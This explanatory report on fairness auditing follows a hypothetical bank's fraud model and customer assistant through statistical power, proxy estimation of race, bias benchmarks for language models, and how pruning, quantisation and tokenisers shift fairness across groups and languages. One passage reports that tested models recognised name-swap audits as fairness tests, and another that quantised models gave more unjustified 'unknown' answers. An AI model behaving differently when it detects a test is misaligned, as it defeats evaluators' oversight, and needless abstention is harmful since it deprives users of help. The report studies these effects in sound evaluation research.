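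*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) separates disparities that a test can detect from those that are unacceptable. With ten million payments in each group, a test could detect the difference between rates of 0.50% and 0.51%, which hardly anyone would consider unfair. With 500 payments in each group, it would probably miss a rate twice as high in one group as in the other. The bank should therefore compare the confidence interval for the disparity with the largest disparity it will accept, and decide beforehand what to do if the interval includes that limit. It could collect more data or refuse to release the model until someone has shown that the disparity is within the limit.

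A fixed limit without an interval treats groups of all sizes alike. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest group in which a test can detect a disadvantage. If a model turns down 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members for the test to find a statistically significant disadvantage, even if all of them are turned down. Combining characteristics quickly produces groups that are too small. The bank may have many payments by recent immigrants and many by customers over 70, but very few by recent immigrants over 70.

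The uncertainty of an error rate depends on the number of relevant cases. At a fraud rate of 0.08%, 5,000 payments contain about four frauds, so the bank could learn almost nothing about the share of group B's frauds that the model misses. Payments by the same customer are also not independent, since a model that treats one customer's habits as suspicious may refuse her payments every week. If 100 customers made the 5,000 payments, the interval would understate the uncertainty. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) gives a similar case from medicine, where one comparison of two racial groups depended on 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, from only 38 and 24 patients.

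The same paper shows that a verdict near a limit can change when the same model is run with different settings for the computer's arithmetic, which can slightly alter the outputs. The researchers checked whether each fairness gap stayed on the same side of a limit of 0.05 under different settings. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval included the limit changed, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the results, and the verdicts share data, so the exact proportions mean little.

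Roy and colleagues point out that a test may find no disparity because there is none, because it used the wrong inputs, or because the group was too small, and that the printed output looks the same in each case. A report that the bank found no significant difference is of little use unless it also gives the group sizes and the smallest difference the test could have detected.

### When nobody knows who is in which group

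These calculations assume that the bank knows which payments belong to group B, but often it does not. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) lists several reasons. American credit law originally restricted the collection of such data so that lenders could not use them to discriminate. Privacy rules can stop one government agency from sharing data with another. Where disclosure is voluntary, some people will reasonably choose not to reveal details such as their sexual orientation, and those who answer may differ from those who do not.

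Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) write in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that US rules still generally bar lenders from asking applicants their race, except for mortgages. Black and colleagues, however, write that lenders have an option to collect it but avoid doing so, partly because regulators accept estimates. The standard estimation method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname with where they live. Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname belong to group X and 30% to group Y, and a district is home to 0.01% of all X and 0.04% of all Y. For somebody with that surname in that district, the weights are 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 for X and 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012 for Y, so the estimated chance that the person belongs to Y is 0.012 ÷ 0.019, or about 63%.

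Such estimates can distort the measured disparity. If a fifth of the payments that the bank assigned to group B really came from group A, the measured rate for group B would be about 0.8 × 1.0% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 0.9%, and the gap would look smaller than it is. Xin and colleagues show that this kind of mixing generally pulls estimates towards the majority. Mistakes that follow a pattern can also make a gap look larger. If the method recognised recent immigrants mainly in poor districts, and the model refused more payments there, group B's measured rate would be too high. Xin and colleagues compared estimated with self-reported race in data on car insurance in North Carolina and found errors related to districts' racial make-up and wealth.

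BISG estimates only race and ethnicity. Black and colleagues report that lenders often lack data on national origin and disability and have no established way to estimate them. The bank could look for customers who opened their accounts with a foreign passport, but this would include people who arrived 20 years ago and miss people who have since changed passports. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that conclusions based on substitute data can differ from those based on the real data. The bank could check its substitute by asking a sample of customers when they arrived, with their consent and using the answers only for this check.

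Many lenders also keep group data away from the people who build models, for fear that the modellers might use race in a decision. At some firms the modellers could not see the results of the fairness tests either. One engineer told Black and colleagues that a model team might learn only that it had to change the model, not how. Another firm gave its modellers a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's group, and limited how often they could use it so that nobody could work out the group data from repeated runs. If the bank's data scientists never see which customers are in group B, somebody else has to run the test and tell them enough to fix the problem.

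### Bias tests for language models

The bank's assistant produces text, so it has no single decision to count. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes two kinds of benchmark for such models. Template tests usually compare how likely a model finds two versions of a sentence, such as "the nurse said that she" and "the nurse said that he". Multiple-choice tests count how often a model picks a stereotyped answer. In one multiple-choice test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), some questions lack the information needed to answer them. For example, a text says only that an old man and a young man were at a cash machine, and the question is which of them could not work it. The right answer is that there is not enough information to tell.

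These benchmarks are inexpensive to run and easy to repeat, and developers publish results from them. One of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with its models, includes BBQ and a test of political even-handedness. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model performs similarly to its predecessors on prompts about bias and integrity. The bank cannot tell from these results whether the model explains card fees equally well to all its customers.

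A second approach is to change only a name or a group in a prompt and see whether the answer changes. The method comes from labour economics, where researchers sent employers identical résumés with different names, and applicants with white-sounding names got more calls. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage of being first on a list was at least as large as any difference between groups.

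These results are reassuring about obvious discrimination by name, but the test could have missed small differences, especially in the rankings for loans and patients. The models also often recognised the test when they saw four identical applications under different names. They ranked them all equal and, when asked later what the request was for, called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers therefore had to base their rankings on applications of varying quality to disguise the purpose.

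Swapping names can also suggest bias where there is none, because language models react to almost any change in wording. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to 14.9% of 919 medical questions when the patient's gender was swapped, and to 14.1% when a sentence was merely reworded. The first figure alone would look like serious bias. The same method can still detect bias, as it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. If the bank swaps names in customers' questions, it should also reword the questions without changing the names, and check whether the changes in the answers consistently favour one group.

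A fairness test that signals users' race or gender only by name could pass a model that treats people differently because of how they write. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested three models with 14.8 million prompts asking for advice on health, pay or the law, and signalled users' race and gender by name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label. With names, the answers for black and white users were nearly the same on average. With dialect or explicit labels they often differed, and for GPT-5.2's legal advice even the direction of the difference depended on the signal. Removing names does not solve the problem either, since models can infer a person's group from ordinary prose, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) notes.

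The way people write matters most for the bank's assistant, because many recent immigrants will use it in a second language. The bank can test this by scoring each language separately. It might write 400 questions that its help pages answer, translate them into Polish, and count the correct replies in each language. If the assistant gets 94% right in English and 85% in Polish, the margins of error are about 2 and 4 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Using the same questions in both languages keeps the difficulty equal. But professional translations are tidier than real messages, so the bank also needs a sample of what customers write, including English with the mistakes learners make.

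### Testing a model before anyone knows its use

A supplier could object that nobody can test a general-purpose model for fairness, since fairness depends on what people use it for. Some evidence supports this view. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared standard tests of gender stereotypes about occupations with the more realistic tasks of writing bedtime stories, descriptions of users and exercises for learning English. Among seven models, the least biased on the standard tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than chance would predict. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023), a review of 77 papers that propose bias tests, argues that a useful test must state the concern behind it, which outcomes would be good or bad, and how the test captures them. A supplier can hardly do this for every buyer without knowing how each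 will use the model.

The objection is convincing for a single bias score, and the bank would be unwise to choose its supplier by BBQ results, but it is weaker for differences that would carry over into almost any use. If a supplier finds that its model gets facts wrong more often in Polish than in English, the bank has good reason to expect problems with its Polish-speaking customers, even though the supplier did not test the model for the bank's use. The system card that lists BBQ also has a section on factual honesty in different languages, which is much more relevant to the bank.

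*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) divides the work in a similar way. It recommends that suppliers study how their development decisions affect fairness and disclose whom they serve, while organisations that deploy a model evaluate it rigorously, since they are closer to the users. A supplier's results can tell the bank which groups and languages to examine first, but they cannot replace the bank's own tests. For example, if the bank's help pages are only in English, even a model with perfect Polish could give Polish-speaking customers worse answers.

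## How speed, memory and fairness affect one another

The bank's fraud model could pass its latency, memory and fairness tests and still break one of those limits in use if the tests ran on different versions of the model. Engineers usually make a trained model smaller or faster by changing the numbers inside it, for example by removing some of them (pruning) or storing them less precisely (quantisation). These changes can also lead the model to make different mistakes.

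### Pruning and rare cases

Magnitude pruning is based on the assumption that weights close to zero contribute little to the output. During training, an engineer sets the smallest weights to zero, trains the others further, and repeats this until, say, 90% of the weights are zero. Software that skips the zeros then needs less memory and time.

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) measured how pruning, or removing weights from a model, changes its accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet. They trained 30 models at each level of pruning to separate its effect from the random variation between training runs. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Removing 90% lowered average accuracy to 72.6%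 and caused such changes in 637 classes. The classes that lost accuracy lost far more, on average, than the others gained.

Rounding the weights to 8 bits affected only 119 or 144 classes, depending on the method. Even these counts are a little high, because about 50 of 1,000 classes would seem affected by chance at the study's 5% significance level. Some of the losses were also on poor test images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the given label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the images that pruned models classified differently, compared with 9% of the others.

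*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) looked at groups of people, using a model that classified whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, so a model could misclassify nearly all of them and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. The figures after pruning are calculated from the relative changes in the paper.

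| | Full model | 95% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| Men wrongly labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Women wrongly labelled blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond men missed | 63% | 68% |
| Blond women missed | 19% | 27% |

The paper emphasises the false positive rate, which rose after pruning by about 50% for men and 6% for women. The share of blond people that the model missed, however, rose more for women. Pruning affected men and women unequally, but which group it harmed more depends on the error rate used.

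### How quantisation rounds the numbers

Marie and Fujita (2025), in *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, give the standard formula for simple quantisation. An engineer takes a group of weights, calculates a scale from the largest one, and stores each weight as a whole number of steps on that scale:

scale = largest weight ÷ (2^(bits − 1) − 1)

stored number = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest whole number

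Multiplying the stored number by the scale gives back an approximate weight. Suppose a group contains weights of 0.70, 0.23 and 0.04:

| Bits | Scale | 0.70 becomes | 0.23 becomes | 0.04 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0055 | 0.70 | 0.231 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

These small errors rarely change an answer that the model strongly prefers, but they can change a close one. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026), answers about which a model was uncertain were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. The fraud model's close decisions are about payments that score near the refusal threshold. If recent immigrants' honest payments score there more often than other customers' do, rounding will change more of the decisions about them.

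### Bias in compressed language models

Hua and colleagues made one 8-bit and four 4-bit versions of each of ten language models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They compared 5.1 million answers, question by question, on 13 bias benchmarks. Only 11.4% of the average bias scores changed significantly, and they were about as likely to improve as to worsen. Individual answers changed much more often. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, 13% to 14% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, although the average did not change significantly. The paper's most striking figure, 21%, comes from conversations judged by an automatic classifier that the researchers found unreliable on two similar benchmarks, so the multiple-choice figures are more reliable.

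The number of bits mattered more than the size of the model. The 8-bit versions significantly changed about 2% of the average scores, and the 4-bit versions 9% to 13%. Rounding also changed how the models ranked on bias. On the conversation benchmark, Qwen 2.5 3B went from fifth least biased to least biased after simple 4-bit rounding. The bank therefore couldn't safely choose the least biased model at full precision and quantise it afterwards.

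Compression can also change a model's bias in opposite directions for different groups while barely changing the average. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, applied 11 compression methods to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. When they rounded Llama 3.1 8B to 3 bits with a method called OmniQuant, its preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 percentage points on items about men and fell by about 4 on items about women. The overall change was close to zero. Removing 15% of the model's layers, a form of pruning, raised the preference by about 7 points on items about men and lowered it by about 9 on items about women.

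A lower bias score can also come with more unjustified "unknown" answers. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) ran the BBQ benchmark on 50 quantised versions of ten smaller models, at 8 and 4 bits. Twenty-six versions gave fewer biased answers, but 20 of those also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. The most extreme case was an 8-bit version of SmolLM2 1.7B, which gave 15 percentage points fewer biased answers and 16 points more unjustified "unknown" answers, while its accuracy stayed at about 43%. If the bank's assistant changed like this, its bias score would improve while customers got less help.

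In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested four models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, using three quantization methods (GPTQ, AWQ and SmoothQuant) at 3, 4 and 8 bits. The results give some reassurance, since most 8-bit versions behaved much like the originals and differences between groups were mostly stable, though unfairness grew when models had to write out a decision. The BBQ bias score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.8 to 7.0 with AWQ at 4 bits and to 13.0 at 3 bits. The 3-bit version's accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell from 63% to 43%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have stopped its release. The 4-bit version is more worrying because it scored slightly higher than the original on that test, which would therefore have missed the increase in bias.

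### Quality in different languages

The evidence only partly supports the idea that compression mainly damages whatever is rare in the training data, in which case small languages should be affected most. Wu and colleagues found that compression reduced accuracy by a larger proportion on well-known facts than on obscure ones, although the models were still more accurate on the well-known facts.

Marie and Fujita tested translation between English and 55 languages with five models, and reported detailed scores for six of the languages. Llama 3.1 8B, quantised to 4 bits with the bitsandbytes software, lost 0.3 points on an automatic quality score when translating from French and 7.7 when translating from Bengali. Llama 3.3 70B lost at most 0.6 points in any of the six languages with three of the four 4-bit methods, but with bitsandbytes it lost 4.4 in Bengali and 6.2 in Zulu. At 2 bits, smaller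 models' scores fell sharply even with the best method. Qwen3 8B lost 2 points when translating into Japanese and 16 into Bengali. Marie and Fujita warn that these scores are not comparable across languages, so the differences are only a rough guide.

Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, gave small recent models a ten-option multiple-choice test in eight languages before and after rounding the models to 4 bits. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in five of the languages.

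| | English | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, original | 65.5 | 58.5 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 49.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, 4-bit | 61.2 | 52.9 | 37.2 | 52.9 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, original | 66.0 | 61.2 | 55.4 | 3.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B, 4-bit | 66.2 | 62.8 | 52.7 | 1.5 | 23.0 |

Gemma lost 11 points in Arabic but only 4 each in Hindi and English. Qwen lost 3 in Arabic and nothing in English or Russian. Even before quantisation, Qwen's Hindi score was below the 10% expected from guessing, so its Hindi results reveal little about the effect of rounding. The bank could not use one model's losses to predict which languages would suffer in another. English is not always the most stable language either. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which compares five methods, stereotype scores on one benchmark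 varied more in English than in French, while English was steadier on question answering.

One possible cause of uneven damage is the sample text that many methods use to decide how to round. GPTQ rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to offset the error on that text. AWQ uses the text to find the most active parts of the model, then protects their weights by scaling them up before rounding. Engineers usually choose English text. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) tested text in many languages instead. For Llama 3.1 8B at 4 bits with AWQ, average perplexity over ten languages, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 14.88 to 14.64. With GPTQ, accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test rose from 48.9% to 50.5%, which could be chance.

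Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, quantised Llama 3.3 70B to 4, 3 and 2 bits using English, Norwegian or Malayalam sample text. Quantisation shrank the file from 131 gigabytes to as little as 23. They tested the resulting models in English and Norwegian and found no significant benefit from changing the sample text. The paper's title is broader than the experiment supports, because the experiment compares only sample texts and tests only one language besides English. The results are still good evidence that the choice of sample matters little for a large model and a language in Latin script.

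The evidence that quantization harms some languages more than others is stronger for small models at very low precision. Thomas (2026) found in *Language-Conditional Dequantization* that rounding two models of about 3 billion parameters to 3 bits with GPTQ worsened perplexity two to four times as much in other languages as in English. Adding small corrections for each language recovered 70% to 83% of the perplexity loss for languages in non-Latin scripts, but only 17% to 28% of the loss in accuracy on a knowledge test.

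Automatic tests may miss some of the harm from quantisation. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024) covers models of 8 to 103 billion parameters in more than 20 languages and reports that human raters noticed damage even where automatic scores showed none. If the bank quantises its assistant, Polish speakers should read some of its Polish replies.

### Tokens and unequal waiting

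An uncompressed model can also serve customers unequally, because the same message becomes more tokens in some languages than in others. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, builds its vocabulary mostly from English text, so common English words become single tokens, while words in other scripts may break into single characters or smaller pieces.

*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into Indian languages. The ratios below show how many tokens each language needs for every English token.

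| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

GPT-5 uses the same tokeniser as GPT-4o. Sarvam, an Indian company, designed its tokeniser for these languages, which suggests that much of the gap is avoidable. Claude and Gemini could not be measured because their makers do not publish their tokenisers.

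Arimbur and colleagues counted tokens but did not time replies, though the waiting time can be calculated from the bank's figures. At the assistant's usual pace, a reply of 300 English tokens takes about 6.5 seconds. The same reply in Punjabi would have about 786 tokens with GPT-4o's tokeniser and take about 16 seconds. It would also fill 2.62 times as much of the KV cache, so the card that holds seven long English conversations would hold two in Punjabi. Arimbur and colleagues estimate that a support bot on GPT-4o with 100,000 chats a month would cost about 57,000 rupees in English and 148,000 in Punjabi, if their ratios also hold for chats.

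A limit on the time per output token would not reveal any of this, because each token takes 20 milliseconds in both languages. Streaming helps, since even the Punjabi text would appear about three times as fast as people read. But if the bank checks each reply before showing it, Punjabi speakers wait 10 seconds longer. If it cuts replies off at 300 tokens, Punjabi speakers get little more than a third of the answer. The bank can find the difference by asking the same questions in each language, as it would to compare accuracy, and timing the complete replies.

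### A model changed after its fairness test

Suppose the fraud model has 4 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits. It wrongly refuses 0.65% of 100,000 honest payments by recent immigrants and 0.50% of 2 million by other customers. The ratio of 1.3 is within the bank's limit of 1.5, and the head of compliance approves the model.

However, the model's memory use peaks at 8.5 gigabytes, and the servers allow only five for each copy. Nobody had told the data scientists about that limit. The operations staff round the weights to 4 bits, which brings the peak down to 2.5 gigabytes. They check that the model still catches nearly as much fraud, and release it. The new version wrongly refuses 0.90% of recent immigrants' honest payments and 0.50% of other customers', a ratio of 1.8. The overall rate of wrong refusals has risen only from 0.51% to 0.52%, so the check on the average shows nothing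 unusual.

These figures are invented, and none of the studies above tested a payment model. But they follow the pattern that Wu and colleagues saw in language models, where a steady average hid changes within groups. The earlier tests now stand as follows:

| Earlier test | After quantisation |
|---|---|
| Peak memory | Out of date, since the change was meant to reduce it |
| Latency | Out of date, though probably better than before |
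| Average accuracy | Probably close, and cheap to repeat |
| Wrongful refusals by group | Unknown until somebody repeats the test |
| Refusal threshold | Doubtful, because rounding can shift the scores |
| Refusals by the bank's fixed rules | Still valid, because the rules did not change |

The data scientists knew that the fairness result came from the 16-bit version, but not that anybody had changed the model. The operations staff knew about the change, but may never have seen the fairness test. The head of compliance had approved "the fraud model" without knowing that its precision mattered. None of them knew enough to see that the test needed rerunning. This problem is most likely where the model team hands over its files and leaves the rest to others, as some teams did in the study by Nahar and Lewis. If the data scientists had known about the five-gigabyte limit from the start, they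 could have quantised the model before testing it.

The bank can rerun the test with little extra work by scoring the same stored payments with both versions and looking at the decisions that changed. Hooker and colleagues proposed a similar comparison in 2020 as a way to pick examples for people to inspect when nobody has recorded which group each example belongs to. Using the same payments also makes it easier to detect a real difference with a small test set. Suppose the bank has only 5,000 honest payments by recent immigrants, of which the old version refuses 35 and the new one 45. That difference could easily be chance if the two versions had scored different payments. But if the new version refuses 14 payments that the old one approved, and approves 4 that the old one refused, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

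The bank has less control over its assistant. If the supplier quantised it without changing the model's name, the bank might not notice unless it repeated a fixed set of questions in each language.

### Choosing among versions

The data scientists now prepare several versions and test each one on everything:

| Version | Peak memory | p99 latency | Frauds caught | Ratio of wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
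| Original, 16-bit | 8.5 GB | 55 ms | 83% | 1.3 |
| Original, 8-bit | 4.5 GB | 48 ms | 83% | 1.4 |
| Original, 4-bit | 2.5 GB | 40 ms | 82% | 1.8 |
| Smaller model, 8-bit | 2.5 GB | 30 ms | 79% | 1.2 |

The memory limit rules out the 16-bit version and the fairness limit rules out the 4-bit one. Of the remaining two, the 8-bit original catches more fraud, but the smaller model is faster and treats the two groups more equally.

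The bank can work out what the difference means for customers. Suppose it sees 3,000 frauds a day and 200,000 honest payments by recent immigrants, and both versions wrongly refuse 0.50% of other customers' payments. Each day, the smaller model would miss 120 more frauds and wrongly refuse 200 fewer payments by recent immigrants.

The comparison also depends on the refusal threshold. Lowering it catches more fraud but refuses more legitimate payments, so each version has a curve of possible results. The data scientists should plot frauds caught against wrongful refusals for each version and each group. They might find that the 8-bit version, with a higher threshold, avoids those 200 refusals and still catches 81% of frauds. In that case the smaller model's remaining advantages would be its speed and size, and perhaps a lower ratio between the groups.

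Combining the measures into one score would still require somebody to decide how many missed frauds are as bad as one wrongful refusal. That is a judgement about customers and money, and the data scientists have no special authority to make it. The bank's requirements don't assign it to anyone. The head of payments decides what happens when a version is too slow, and the head of compliance decides when one is too unequal, but both remaining versions pass. The two managers could choose together, or their common superior could. If the bank names nobody, the data scientists will probably release the 8-bit version because it catches more fraud, and neither manager will have considered the 200 refusals.

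## Which qualities get tested, and why some do not

The bank's data scientists tested every version of the fraud model for memory use, latency, frauds caught and wrongful refusals. Few real teams seem to be so thorough. To find out what teams test, researchers have asked practitioners, read the test code of public projects and scored the evaluations that developers publish. All of this evidence suggests that fairness tests are rare. The evidence on speed conflicts. Almost every project's code includes efficiency tests, but few interviewees describe a latency requirement.

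### What practitioners say they test

In August and September 2025, Lewis and colleagues asked 22 practitioners which properties of machine-learning models they usually test or should test. The practitioners came from a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial company. They gave 128 answers in their own words, which the researchers sorted into 44 groups. Accuracy and related measures made up about 19% of the answers. Latency, bias and "inference quality" made up about 6% each, and most groups contained only one or two answers.

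Lewis and colleagues conclude that testing today is mostly about the quality of predictions. The figures are less lopsided than that suggests, because they are shares of answers, not of people, and the 22 respondents gave nearly six answers each on average. Accuracy's 19% is about 24 answers, or roughly one per person, and anyone who wrote "accuracy, F1 and recall" counted three times. Latency's 6% is about eight answers, so as many as eight respondents may have mentioned it unprompted.

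But respondents could also list qualities they thought they should test, whether or not they did. A data scientist who has never timed a model could truthfully name latency, so the survey probably overstates how many people test it. The answers about bias are even harder to interpret. Only two answers named fairness, while about eight named bias, which can mean unequal treatment of groups or, in statistics, any systematic error.

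### What the test code checks

Researchers can read test code to see what developers test, without relying on anyone's memory or good intentions. Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, read samples of the tests in 11 open-source projects, including a self-driving platform, a voice assistant and a program that files scanned documents. They started with about 30,000 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, took the 500 most popular, and kept projects that contained a model, had at least five test files, and used Python or C/C++ for their tests.

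The researchers identified 17 properties that the tests check. At least 90% of the projects tested correctness, consistency (whether the same input gives the same result) and efficiency. Bias and fairness were among the least tested properties, accounting for 6% of tests in recommendation systems and 2% in language software. For computer vision, the paper reports 3.9% in its abstract and 5% in its results.

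The discrepancy matters little, because both figures overstate the share of tests for group fairness. Openja and colleagues put tests for overfitting and inductive bias (the assumptions that a type of model starts from) in the same category as fairness tests. The project with the highest share, 6.3%, is deepchem, which predicts the properties of molecules. Other tests in the category switch a "bias parameter", a constant that a layer of the model adds to its result, on and off. None of the tests the researchers describe in detail compares groups of people, so the true share of fairness tests may be close to zero.

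"Efficiency" is a similarly broad label, covering the time a model takes to answer, training time, data storage and calls between programs. Only 3.6% of the efficiency tests concerned deployment, while about half concerned data preparation, shared helper code and infrastructure. One example in the paper times a helper function and logs the result but sets no limit, so the test cannot fail because the function is slow.

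About half of the projects had memory tests. Openja and colleagues define these mainly by errors such as leaks, where a program fails to give back memory it no longer needs. A program without leaks can still exceed the bank's limit of five gigabytes. Tests of speed, stability and resource use under load made up only 1.6% of all tests on average, and the share of end-to-end tests of a whole product rounded to zero.

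These 11 projects are also unusually well tested, because the researchers left out any with fewer than five test files. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found no unit tests (small automatic checks of single pieces of code) in 68% of 9,129 open-source deep-learning projects. They counted a project as tested if it had a Python file with "test" in its name or path. In machine learning, such a file may only run the model on its test data, so the true share without unit tests could be higher.

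Wang and colleagues sorted the properties that unit tests check into inputs and outputs, error messages, metrics, configuration, variables and "other". They had no category for speed, memory or fairness. Their sample came from a website that links research papers to code, so many of the projects probably never had customers who could complain about slow responses.

### Why code and interviews disagree about speed

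Almost all of the projects that Openja and colleagues studied test efficiency, but only three of the 45 practitioners Nahar and Lewis interviewed reported a latency requirement. Both findings can be true because a developer who finds a function slow can write a test that times it, even if nobody has set a limit. One such test is enough for a project to count as testing efficiency.

The two studies also cover different software. Most of the organisations that Nahar and Lewis studied split the work between teams, so one team had to tell another about any latency limit. The developers of an open-source voice assistant can run the whole program on their own computers and see for themselves whether it is slow.

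The most important difference is that the efficiency tests mostly measure the speed of code, not of a deployed model. At the bank, an automatic test might time the function that reads card numbers. It could pass every night even if the fraud check took half a second during the busiest hour. The code study is therefore good evidence that developers know how to time a program, but weak evidence that they measure a deployed model's p99 latency.

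### What companies check and what they publish

Outsiders can rarely read a company's test code, but Google's engineers gave a partial view of their testing in 2017. *The ML Test Score*, by Breck, Cai and colleagues, lists 28 tests for machine-learning systems in production, based on the company's experience and on interviews with the maintainers of 36 systems. No more than 80% of the teams surveyed used any one test, though at least half had made some progress on most of the tests.

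The list covers several of the qualities that the bank cares about. One test checks whether each input to the model is useful enough to justify the latency, memory use and other overhead it adds. Another checks whether the model is good enough on every important slice of the data, such as the users in one country. Breck and colleagues suggest making this a condition of release, for example by requiring that the error on a given slice be below 5% and no more than 1% worse than in the previous version. A third test checks whether predictions differ between groups of users. The adoption figures are too old to show what Google's teams do now, but instructions for testing a model by group have been public for nine years.

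The bank cannot read the test code for its assistant's model either, so it depends on what the supplier publishes. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They scored the reports on seven topics, including bias and unequal performance across groups. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to interpret the result. First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

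The method probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these topics, so a study that ignored bias would be unlikely to appear under bias, but a developer's report that ignored it scored zero. The paper's quarterly figures for the 186 release reports average about 0.56, so the 0.77 may include evaluations that developers published later.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting on bias has declined. The average score for bias reporting fell from about 0.9 in the first half of 2024 to about 0.4 over the next four quarters. It then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, although that quarter includes only 11 models. Quarterly averages also depend on which companies released models, but the researchers saw declines within companies too. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for the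 most recent one studied. The scores for reporting on unequal performance, which are more relevant to the bank's Polish-speaking customers, showed no clear trend in 2024 and 2025, ranging from about 0.5 to 1.0.

These scores measure reporting, and a company can run a test without publishing it, perhaps because it found a bias it cannot explain. The scores also reflect how much detail a developer gives, not how good the test was. Still, the researchers' interviews with ten representatives of model developers in September 2025 suggest that some of the gaps are in the testing itself. One representative said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

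### Why teams test accuracy without a requirement

Nahar and Lewis argue that model teams do not test latency, memory use or fairness because nobody has given them requirements for these qualities. This explanation fits much of the evidence but cannot be complete, because some teams, such as the Brazilian one that sorted policy proposals, measured accuracy even though they had no agreed target for it.

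Accuracy gets tested partly because it is easy to measure. A team needs labelled examples to train a model like the bank's, so it already has the data, and the usual software can print the score after every run. A load test or a comparison between groups needs information that the team may not have, such as the number of payments per second or which customers are recent immigrants.

A team is less likely to run a resource-intensive test that nobody asked for, so a written requirement probably matters least for accuracy and most for fairness. This is an inference from the pattern, and interviewee P14a's case suggests that a requirement alone may not be enough.

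### Why latency and memory tests come late

Difficulty is a poor explanation for missing latency and memory tests, because Lewis and colleagues' respondents rated both among the five easiest attributes to test. Some may have been thinking of timing one request on an idle machine rather than testing under load. But a team that finds the simple test easy has little excuse for skipping it.

For *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), Shome, Cruz and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about turning experimental models into working products. Data scientists usually begin in a notebook, where they run the code one piece at a time, look at each result and decide whether to continue. If a column of numbers looks wrong, they fix it. Once the same code runs automatically every night, nobody is looking at the results, so engineers have to write checks to detect such errors.

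Shome and colleagues call this postponed work "oversight debt". Programmers use "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The researchers argue that oversight debt is different because even a careful data scientist with tidy code accumulates it simply by working in a notebook. Companies that budget only for tidying the code will therefore underestimate the work.

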